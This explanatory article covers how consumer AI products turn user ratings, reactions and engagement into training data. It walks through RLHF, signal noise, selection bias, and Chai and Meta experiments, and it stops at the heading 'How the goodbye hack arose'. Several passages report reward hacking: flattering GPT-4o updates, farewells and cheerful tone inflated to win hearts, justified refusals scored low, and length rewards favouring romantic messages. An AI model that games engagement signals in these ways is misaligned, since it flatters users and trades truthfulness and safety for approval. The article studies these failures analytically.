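# User ratings and engagement data from consumer AI products as training data

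## What user feedback does in the training of a language model

Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants record what users type, how they rate the answers and what they do next, and several train later models on those records. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of training material: public text from the internet, material from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. In August 2026 OpenAI gave the same list for its GPT-5.6 models. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company can use a conversation when a user presses a feedback button or otherwise allows it. Many users pay nothing, so their data are one possible return on the cost of serving them.

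### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model has absorbed many facts, but it follows instructions unreliably. It may answer a question with a list of similar questions, for example, because web pages often contain such lists. Further training, called post-training, turns this model into an assistant.

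OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early 2022 version of its GPT-3 model, is the standard example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. Contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user submits), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Engineers call this step supervised fine-tuning.

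Most people can pick the better of two answers faster than they can write a good one, so the next step relies on comparisons. The model produced four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each recording which of two answers the contractor preferred. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the contractor only judged it to be better than the other one.

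No company can ask a person about every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgement. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry formula:

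P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. During training, each pair adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, in which case training raises B's score relative to A's.

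In the next step, reinforcement learning, the assistant model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. People take no part in this loop, so the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for it needed no labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model is a rough fit to a limited number of judgements. A model trained hard against it can find answers that score well and that people dislike, which is one form of reward hacking (raising the measured reward in ways the designers did not want). As a brake, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a given answer, the quantity that training tries to raise is

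score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

An answer that has become much more probable than it was under the starting model needs a correspondingly higher score to offset the penalty. The constant β sets how strong the penalty is. Textbooks call this penalty the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

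Companies usually repeat this sequence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers revise the preference data, reward models and safety policies. One reason to keep collecting data is that the model changes. Strictly defined, on-policy data come from the same version of the model that is being trained. Lambert uses the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models. He calls such data particularly important for RLHF but concedes that there is little published evidence for this. If he is right, a product in daily use has an advantage, because its users react to a recent model every day.

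Software has also replaced human judgement in some training. It can check whether a sum is right or whether a program passes its tests, and the result can serve as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for such reasoning and agent work (an agent is a model that carries out a series of actions). Ratings matter most for work that no program can check, such as advice, conversation and tone.

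### Three uses of product data

When training a language model, developers can use data from a product as prompts, as a reward, or to test which model to release. People often call all three "training on user data", although they require different things from the user and have different risks.

Prompts show what people want from a model. A company can reuse them without users' opinions, because the current model can write new answers and a contractor, a reward model or an automatic check can judge them. The mix of prompts also matters. Among the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering, which are common in public research datasets. The team also trained GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, with roughly a million examples each, and compared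 the resulting models with one trained to imitate example answers to 13,000 prompts. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred the FLAN and T0 models to that one only 30% and 27% of the time. This is only indirect evidence for the value of customers' prompts, because contractors had written most of the 13,000 prompts, some to match uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Contractors had also written the example answers, which may have biased their colleagues towards the model that imitated them. Still, contractors preferred the model trained on far fewer examples by a wide margin, which suggests that training tasks should resemble what people actually ask for, whoever writes them.

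When a company uses reactions as a reward, users' own tastes shape the model's answers. A thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers replaces the contractor's label, and behaviour such as keeping a suggested edit can do the same. Developers can train a reward model, called a user signal model, on these reactions and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score higher. When users rate one answer at a time, there is no pair to compare, so the reward model estimates the probability that an answer will get the reaction.

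Companies also use feedback to choose among models that are already trained. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a model and compares how the groups behave. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs such a test on a small number of users before it updates ChatGPT, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, many of them combining several separately tested adjustments. If a company keeps whichever version users like best, then over enough rounds it will tune the product to users' liking, as training on ratings does, even if it never trains a reward model on those ratings.

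One project at Meta combined all three. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took prompts from the company's chatbot, trained a reward model on users' heart reactions there, and compared the resulting assistants in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. They also proposed using the reward model's score to stop a release that users would like less.

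The separation is essential for estimating what product data are worth. A company can pay people to write prompts or compare answers, but an A/B test is harder to buy because it needs a live product that people use for their own purposes.

### Paid annotators and users

Instead of relying on users' reactions, developers can hire paid annotators to write, compare or grade answers under written guidelines. OpenAI hired about 40 for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues considered that high for such a complex task, and researchers in an earlier summarization project had agreed with each other at about the same rate. Some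 of the noise in preference data comes from real differences of opinion, which screening can't remove.

This control takes money and time. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000 and lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still refining the instructions. Companies must book sought-after specialists, such as those in mathematics or programming, weeks ahead. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reach a final model.

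Annotators also judge answers to prompts that other people wrote. Those who labelled data for InstructGPT had to guess what customers wanted using only the text of their prompts. Annotators' own preferences affect the product too. OpenAI (2022) attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

Users know what they wanted and often find out whether the answer worked. But they follow no guidelines, nobody checks their labels, and they rate answers only when they feel like it. Han and colleagues make the case for user feedback, arguing that trained annotators do not represent the goals and values of ordinary users at large scale. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of the developers of ChatGPT, with the suggestion that the person who writes a prompt perhaps should not judge the answer, because people reward agreement with themselves.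 Chatbot users who rate answers to their own prompts always do both. This problem appeared in practice in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people and had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How companies began collecting it

InstructGPT already relied on users for prompts, but all its labels came from the contractors. The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. A recurring notice told customers that the company might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out data from customers' finished applications, took no more than 200 prompts from any one account and filtered the training prompts for personal details.

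In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a conversational model, on a public website for adults in the United States, with the stated purpose of learning from the conversations. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that paid crowdwork does not scale far enough and may miss what real users care about. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a short menu of reasons. To check the ratings, the team showed some of the rated messages to crowdworkers, who agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. A message counted as disliked if even one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which raised agreement with dislikes and lowered agreement with likes.

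OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, with the stated aim "to get users' feedback". It added rating buttons and a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports. The launch model had learned from example conversations written by hired trainers and from their rankings of its answers, much as InstructGPT had, rather than from user ratings. At that point, OpenAI mainly asked the public to help find faults, especially harmful answers that might come up in ordinary use.

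*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's experiment with more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from its BlenderBot site. About 30% of participants had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. Evaluators judged 94.4% of responses from the model trained on this data to be good, against 85.3% for the old model. This is early evidence that a public deployment can improve a model, but the team also used paid labour. Three crowdworkers graded each of about 23,000 messages, and the team built its reward model from those grades and the users' feedback.

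The balance between user feedback and paid labels remains unsettled. Meta has trained on users' reactions in production, and OpenAI has trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but Lambert still describes the preference datasets behind the most popular models as mainly the work of professional workforces. Companies can buy labels at a known price and with some control over quality, whereas a company that offers a free chatbot pays to compute every answer, even when the user gives no useful feedback. It is unclear whether a free product yields training data valuable enough to justify its cost.

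## The signals users leave and how much each one tells

A company has to turn users' reactions into labels before it can train on them. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, part of a design guide for AI products, separates explicit feedback, which people give on purpose, from implicit feedback, which a company gets from its usage logs. A thumbs-up is explicit. Copying an answer is implicit, because the user wanted the text and was not trying to grade it. Some actions are both. When users publicly "like" something, they communicate with other people and also help tune a recommendation system.

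### From an action to a label

The finished label is usually a preference pair, a yes/no label on a single answer, or a number.

| Signal | What the company records | Label it can become |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of the request | None by itself |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A button press under an answer | Yes/no |
| Emoji reaction | A heart or other symbol on an answer | Yes/no |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user picked | Preference pair |
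| Written complaint | A comment, or a reason from a menu | "No", with a reason; sometimes a corrected answer |
| Regeneration | A request for another answer to the same prompt | "No" for the old answer, or a pair if the user goes on to use the new one |
| Copying or keeping output | Copied text, or an edit left in place | Yes/no, or the share of the text that survives |
| Tone of the next message | The words of the user's reply | A score from negative to positive |
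| Conversation length | The number of messages | A number, or yes/no for "carried on" |
| Return on later days | Visits within a fixed period | Yes/no, or a number of days |

Every signal in the table except the prompt contains some judgement of the answer, or at least behaviour that a company can read as one.

A side-by-side choice comes closest to a paid annotator's comparison. One person judges two answers to the same prompt, so a hard question or a bad mood affects both answers alike. Thumbs ratings lack this control. One user may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre birthday poem while another gives a thumbs-down to excellent tax advice, if people are harder to please about tax. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings can therefore predict many of them by recognising the subject, without learning much about quality. However, a side-by-side choice, like an annotator's ranking, does not show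 whether either answer was good.

Rating each response gives finer detail than rating a whole conversation. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a conversation with eight answers, a developer has to guess which one went wrong. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser tool for donating chats to research, which lets people rate either the whole conversation or each response. Rating each response is sometimes easier because people do it on the spot.

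People use emoji reactions differently from thumbs, even though the two look alike in a database. A thumbs-up button is for rating a reply, whereas a heart can mean thanks, affection or goodbye. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested five signals for Meta's social chatbots: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user carried on within ten minutes. For most of them, the team trained a model on yes/no labels for whether the signal occurred. When a reaction is rare, nearly all the "no" labels come from people who did nothing.

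Developers can learn more from a written complaint than that the user was dissatisfied. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a scheme from earlier research to sort negative follow-up messages into four types: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something that was missing. Corrections are the most useful to developers, who can write an improved answer and pair it with the original.

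Regeneration is weaker evidence, because the user may have disliked the first answer or may just want more options, such as ten names for a cat. Copying or keeping an answer is closer to actual use, because keeping bad text may cause the user problems later. Makers of coding tools therefore find accepted suggestions attractive. But people also copy text to check it elsewhere, and may keep an edit because they didn't look at it closely.

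A company needs software to score the tone of a user's next message. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tried this on a coding chatbot that Google's own developers use. A language model sorted messages into five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive. The researchers converted these to numbers between −1 and 1 and assigned each number to the answer that came just before the message. The model treated pasted error logs as complaints, so the team had to separate out the words that developers had written themselves and score those again.

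Conversation length and return visits describe a whole conversation or a whole person, so they are weak evidence about the quality of any one answer. They are also only weakly related to other signals. Nam and colleagues compared developers' average tone over four weeks with whether they used the tool at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Han and colleagues studied whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active 8 to 14 days after their first visit, controlling for how much they used it on the first day. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher on that day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If half of users would stay anyway, 8% higher odds means that about 52% stay. Neither study shows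 that better answers brought people back, since people who already like a product may both rate it favorably and return.

### Behaviour with more than one explanation

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, reads the answer and closes the app. A rule that counts continuing the conversation within ten minutes as success would count this as a failure, just as it would if the user had given up. The rule makes more sense for the product Nie and colleagues were building, where people chat with invented characters for entertainment and leaving early may well mean boredom. The developer of a general assistant would need further evidence, such as whether the user asked the same question again an hour later.

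Suppose a user has a good conversation about a job interview and puts a heart on the final message, which wishes them luck and says goodbye. The heart is probably for the earlier advice, but the label goes to the farewell, and a reward model will learn that people like farewells. Meta's researchers found this pattern in their own data. A developer could divide the credit among the earlier answers, but would have to guess how much each one deserves.

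Long conversations are just as ambiguous. In Google's coding chatbot, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with about six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. A longer conversation has more chances to contain a cross or kind word, which explains part of the gap between negative and neutral conversations but doesn't by itself explain why negative ones were longer than positive ones. A likely reason is that developers kept asking the chatbot to fix its mistakes. Rewarding length in that product could therefore reward repeated errors, although the same length in a companionship app might reflect enjoyment.

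In other cases the user's feeling is clear but is a poor guide to how the model should respond. *WildReward* (2026), a study of public chatbot conversations, found users complaining when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for going along with harmful requests, sometimes to encourage it to continue. The developer has to decide whether to train on such reactions, because reading users' tone more accurately won't settle the question.

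### How often users react

Most answers get no rating. When Meta's BlenderBot 3 first went online in 2022, Shuster and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to 3.4% of the smaller model's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.8%. For the larger model, the figures were 4.0% and 2.5%. Rates over roughly the first three months were lower. About 31% of users rated something in that period, but only 19% of conversations contained a rating.

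These people had come to try out a research demonstration. Developers at work rate less often, which Nam and colleagues attribute to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work. The study's figures come from 372 people who had about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks, and exclude anyone with ten requests or fewer. Hearts were rarer still on Meta's main chatbot, where users had to press and hold a message to leave one.

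People do give feedback when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants were supposed to give feedback after each completed analysis. The researchers received 96 submissions for 111 conversations, which they treat as a low estimate of the response rate because one analysis could take several conversations. The rate would probably be lower in a consumer product, because ordinary users don't have the obligation that trial volunteers do.

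| Product | Signal | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, first weeks of data | Thumbs-up | 3.4–4.0% of messages | Shuster and colleagues |
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | Thumbs-up; thumbs-down | 2.3%; 2.2% of messages | Xu and colleagues |
| Google's internal coding chatbot, 2025 | Either thumb | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations | Nam and colleagues |
| Meta's main chatbot, 2025 | Heart | About 0.1% of messages | Han and colleagues |
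| Genomics trial, 2026 | Requested feedback | 96 submissions per 111 conversations | *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* |

At one rating per 1,000 answers, a company must serve 100 million answers to collect 100,000 ratings. The difficulty depends almost entirely on the company's size. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists, puts ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week, or about 107 million an hour. If users rated one answer in 1,000, OpenAI would collect 100,000 ratings in under an hour. A start-up that serves 100,000 answers a day would need almost three years, and it would have replaced the rated model by then.

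Even a very large product can run short of ratings on particular subjects. At the same assumed rate, ChatGPT would get about 1,800 ratings a week on a subject that makes up one message in 10,000, which is not many once they are split among several languages and model versions.

Nam and colleagues detected a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most of these were complaints, which appeared in about 7% of all turns. *WildReward* found a similar imbalance among 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 17% were negative, 82% neutral and roughly 1% positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

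Liu and colleagues also examined WildChat and found far more feedback. They labelled 34 conversations by hand, and in 30 of them the second message contained feedback. Their sample was tiny, but the definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues counted a request for missing information as negative feedback, whereas *WildReward* required an explicit reaction and classed relevant follow-up questions as neutral. Any estimate of how many "free labels" a chat log contains depends on such definitions.

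Software also mislabels messages. In Google's coding chatbot, automatic labels matched the researchers' own 75% of the time (85% for negative messages and 69% for positive ones). Liu and colleagues had more difficulty with WildChat and a second public collection. With their best instructions, the language model GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

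### What random errors cost

Some labels are wrong because the user hit the wrong thumb button, or dismissed the question by picking the left-hand answer without reading either one. If these mistakes don't favour any particular kind of answer, more data can make up for them, and the number of extra labels needed is easy to calculate.

Suppose a share p of users prefers answer A to answer B, and a fraction ε of the labels flip at random. The company records a choice of A from users who preferred A and whose label stayed the same, plus users who preferred B and whose label flipped:

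recorded share = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping each recorded preference with probability ε multiplies the result's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. If 55% of users prefer A and ε is 0.3, the recorded share is 52%, which is two points above an even split instead of five.

Chance variation does not shrink to match. For n labels and a nearly even split, its typical size (the standard error) is about 1/(2√n). To see the smaller margin as clearly as before, the company needs a standard error that is smaller by the same factor of 1 − 2ε. Because the standard error falls only with the square root of n, this means

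labels needed with errors = labels needed without errors / (1 − 2ε)²

At ε = 0.3 the multiplier is 1/0.4², or 6.25. If the company wants the margin in the example to be twice the standard error, it needs 400 perfect labels or 2,500 of these noisy ones. The multiplier is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the labels are random, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

The formula also gives a rough comparison with InstructGPT's paid annotators, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each pair of answers had a correct choice and annotators made errors independently, that agreement rate would imply an error rate of about 16% and a multiplier of 2.2. Users with an error rate of 30% would then have to supply about three labels to match one from an annotator. This estimate treats all disagreement as error, including real differences of taste.

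The calculation assumes that flips are independent of each other and of what the answers say, that each label adds new information, and that users split almost evenly between the two answers. The second assumption fails if one keen user supplies hundreds of labels. When 95% of users prefer the same answer, measuring that share at ε = 0.3 takes about 29 times as many labels as measuring it equally precisely without flips, although finding the more popular answer remains easy. A reward model also learns from many different prompts at once, so the formula is only a guide to how much data it needs.

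An experiment by Nie and colleagues supports the idea that models can learn despite random disagreement among annotators. Three annotators compared each pair of answers. The team trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each. Both models matched unanimous judgements about 71% of the time, up from 67% without this training. When the team tested the second model against single labels, its score rose only from 59.0% to 60.2%. Single labels were good enough for training but showed little of the improvement when used for testing, partly because the test then included pairs that annotators disagree about, which are harder.

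Systematic errors do not average out as a company collects more labels, so extra data can make it more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose 55% of users would prefer answer A if they checked both answers, but only 45% choose it, because answer B flatters them. With 400 labels, the company estimates support for A at 45%, give or take five points. With 40,000 labels, it still estimates 45%, but now give or take half a point.

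Results from BlenderBot give some idea of how much the kind of label matters. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 94,428 ratings from users and another on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers. The user-trained model classified 80.7% of test messages correctly, and the crowdworker-trained model 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels. The test took crowdworkers' unanimous judgements as the truth, which favoured the crowdworker-trained model. Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable raised the user-trained model's accuracy to 82.0%. Adding the remaining user ratings to the crowdworkers' labels produced 89.2%, only 0.4 points more than the crowdworkers' labels alone.

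### When the people who rate are different

Ratings can mislead even if every one is accurate, because dissatisfied users may rate more often than satisfied ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 answers, 80% satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 0.2% of the time and dissatisfied users 1%. The 8,000 satisfying answers then receive 16 thumbs-up and the other 2,000 receive 20 thumbs-down, so measured approval is 16 out of 36, or 44%, rather than 80%.

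With only 36 ratings, chance could move that figure by 16 points or so in either direction. A thousand times as much traffic would remove the chance variation and give 16,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down, which is still 44%. In general, if the true share of satisfying answers is a, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate, then

measured approval = a / (a + k(1 − a))

A company can still use such a biased figure to track change, as long as rating habits stay the same. If a new model satisfies users 85% of the time, the expected count is 17 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, and measured approval rises to 53%. If the company instead keeps the old model but makes the thumbs-up button easier to reach, so that satisfied users rate twice as often, approval rises to 62% even though the answers are no better. An A/B test shows both groups the same buttons, which prevents this error unless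 one model's manner encourages people to rate.

Something similar probably happened with BlenderBot 3. Likes made up about 51% of users' ratings, but crowdworkers judged 83% of a sample of the bot's messages to be good. If users had the same standards as crowdworkers, they would have had to rate bad messages nearly five times as often as good ones to produce that gap. The two groups' standards clearly did not match fully, because a majority of crowdworkers approved of about half the messages that users had disliked. Self-selection and stricter standards among users could both explain the gap, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

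Google PAIR lists several reasons people give ratings, including payment, status, altruism, the pleasure of venting and the hope of better results for themselves. It also warns that users who believe their feedback benefits only the developer may deliberately give bad ratings. The mix of motives will vary by product, so a company can't assume that complaints are always over-represented. Hearts can over-represent praise instead, because there is no matching button for displeasure.

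Self-selection affects training most directly when a company treats the absence of a reaction as a negative label. In the example, counting a thumbs-up as positive and everything else as negative gives 16 positive labels and 9,984 negative ones, and 80% of the negative labels are on answers that satisfied the user. A reward model trained on this data can still rank answers correctly if satisfied users are equally likely to react to every kind of good answer. If they react more often to warm answers than to correct but dry ones, the model will score warm answers higher.

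### What randomisation and weighting can repair

A company can choose conversations at random, show two answers side by side and ask which is better, instead of waiting for users to volunteer ratings. It then controls when the question appears, and knows how many people saw it and how many ignored it. Placing each answer on the left or right at random cancels the effect of any habit of clicking on one side. Differences between generous and harsh raters also matter less, because each person compares two answers.

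Randomisation cannot make people respond. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) likewise notes that randomising what users see in a recommendation system does not remove their self-selection. If 10,000 people see the question, 1,000 answer it and 60% of those choose A, then without assumptions about the other 9,000, support for A among all 10,000 could be between 6% and 96%. If 9,000 people answered, again with 60% for A, the range would shrink to between 54% and 64%. A company could force users to choose before they can continue, but some would then click without reading, which raises ε. Random display also does not correct for flattery, since a flattering answer appeals to users however the company selected them.

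Another approach is to weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of being given. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes this method for recommendation systems. In the example, each thumbs-up had a 0.2% chance of being given, so it counts as 500 answers, and each thumbs-down counts as 100. The 16 thumbs-up then represent 8,000 satisfying answers and the 20 thumbs-down represent 2,000 others, which recovers the true satisfaction rate of 80%. The correction is exact on average if the chances are right, but its results vary widely in small samples because one extra thumbs-up adds 500 answers to the count.

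The chance that a user leaves a rating is hard to know. A company knows the chance that a user is asked when it sets that chance itself, for instance by asking 1% of its free users and 5% of its paying ones, but it doesn't know the chance that the user replies. If the chance of a rating depends on whether the user was satisfied, the company would need to know how satisfied the silent users were to estimate it. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) describes the same obstacle in language datasets, where estimating the true chance of selection requires labels for the examples that nobody selected. The 36 ratings in the example would look exactly the same if only 44% of answers satisfied people and everyone rated 0.36% of the time.

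Companies can more easily correct for differences in topic, since they have that information for every conversation. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes grouping conversations by topic, measuring approval within each group and weighting the groups by their true share of traffic. Suppose coding and writing each make up half of all conversations, but programmers leave 90% of the ratings. If approval is 50% for coding and 90% for writing, the raw average is 54% and the reweighted average is 70%. The method assumes that, within a topic, people are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. If annoyed programmers are more likely to rate than contented ones, the 50% for coding is too low, and reweighting doesn't correct that.

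Comparing signals that have different sources of error can also help. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT separated messages that ask for information or advice ("Asking") from those that ask the model to carry out a task. In a passage that National Review quotes, the study reports that "Asking" messages had higher quality according to both users' direct feedback and an automatic classifier of satisfaction. The classifier does not depend on which users choose to leave ratings, so rating habits alone are less likely to explain the difference.

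To learn about the majority of users, who leave no feedback, a company can pay people to judge a random sample of answers. With 500 answers and a true approval rate of 80%, the estimate would usually fall within four points of the truth, provided that the judges can tell whether the user was satisfied. They may not be able to. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the OpenAI study, reports that human judges hardly agreed about the quality of an interaction. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.13. The two researchers who labelled tone in Google's coding chatbot reached 0.72. It is apparently much harder to judge from a transcript whether a conversation went well than to agree on whether a message sounds annoyed.

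## Training on ratings, reactions and engagement

Chai Research published an early test of training on users' behaviour in March 2023. Its app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, and the company wanted to raise retention, the share of users still active after a given time. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took all the labels for *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* from the app and hired no annotators.

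One label recorded whether the conversation continued after a reply. If the rule required two more messages from the user, the last two replies in every conversation counted as failures, whatever they contained. Another label marked a reply as a failure if the user pressed the retry button to get a different one. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. About 84% of those ratings were four stars, so they rarely distinguished a good reply from a very good one.

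The team trained small reward models on these labels and used them without any reinforcement learning. At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged, but the company has to pay for four replies every time it shows one. With 16 candidates, conversations were about 14% longer than with four, at four times the cost. Each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

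In a 30-day test, Chai gave new users either the plain chatbot or one of three versions with a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have stayed with the plain chatbot, a 30.3% increase means about 13% stayed. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

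The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. A reply can keep someone typing by confusing them or by ending with a question, whereas someone who retries is dissatisfied with a specific reply. Longer conversations can also be a bad sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The romance did not necessarily cause the extra length, because people already attached to the chatbot may have written more messages of every kind. A reward for length would still favour romantic messages.

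In Chai's study, each tenfold increase in training examples, between 62,000 and 24 million, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about five. The paper is a rough source, with some results still given as the placeholder "X%". Its chatbot was a small model that the team had trained on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull.

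### Meta's reward for hearts

Han and colleagues used reactions to change the model itself, whereas Chai only chose among replies that its chatbot had already written. They trained a reward model on a million messages from Meta's main chatbot, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the team raised the share of messages with a heart to 10%. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example.

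Users had reacted to separate answers in separate conversations, so it was unclear whether their reactions could teach a model to compare answers. To test this, the team took a public set of annotators' preference pairs and discarded one answer from each pair, keeping the other answer's label as preferred or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap had almost closed by 100,000 examples. This removes a technical objection to training on single reactions, but it doesn't show that hearts are good labels, because the labels in this experiment came from annotators who had compared both answers.

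Given two new messages, only one of which had received a heart, the reward model could tell which one it was 85% of the time. The team also had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. Those averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in its A/B test, so they accounted for about 90% of the variation. Meta could therefore estimate, before any user saw a new model, whether it would get more hearts than the old one.

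Nobody had trained those ten models to raise the score, so they could not show whether doing so would lead to reward hacking. To find out, the team trained three versions of a chatbot based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each version had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' labels, and the versions differed only in the weight on hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. One run took one to two days on 256 high-end Nvidia chips.

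| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, A/B test | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

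Users left more hearts, though hearts remained rare. Per million responses, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because Meta randomly assigned users to versions but calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent. A few users who put hearts on everything could change the result. This problem is less likely to overturn the aggressive version's gain, which is much further from zero.

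Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, and σ(0.25) is about 0.56, so the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to a typical prompt about 56% of the time. The figure for the moderate version is 52%. The loss is modest, and it is a reward model's estimate. The team did not report asking people to compare the versions.

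Responses changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to offset these low scores.

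### How the goodbye hack arose

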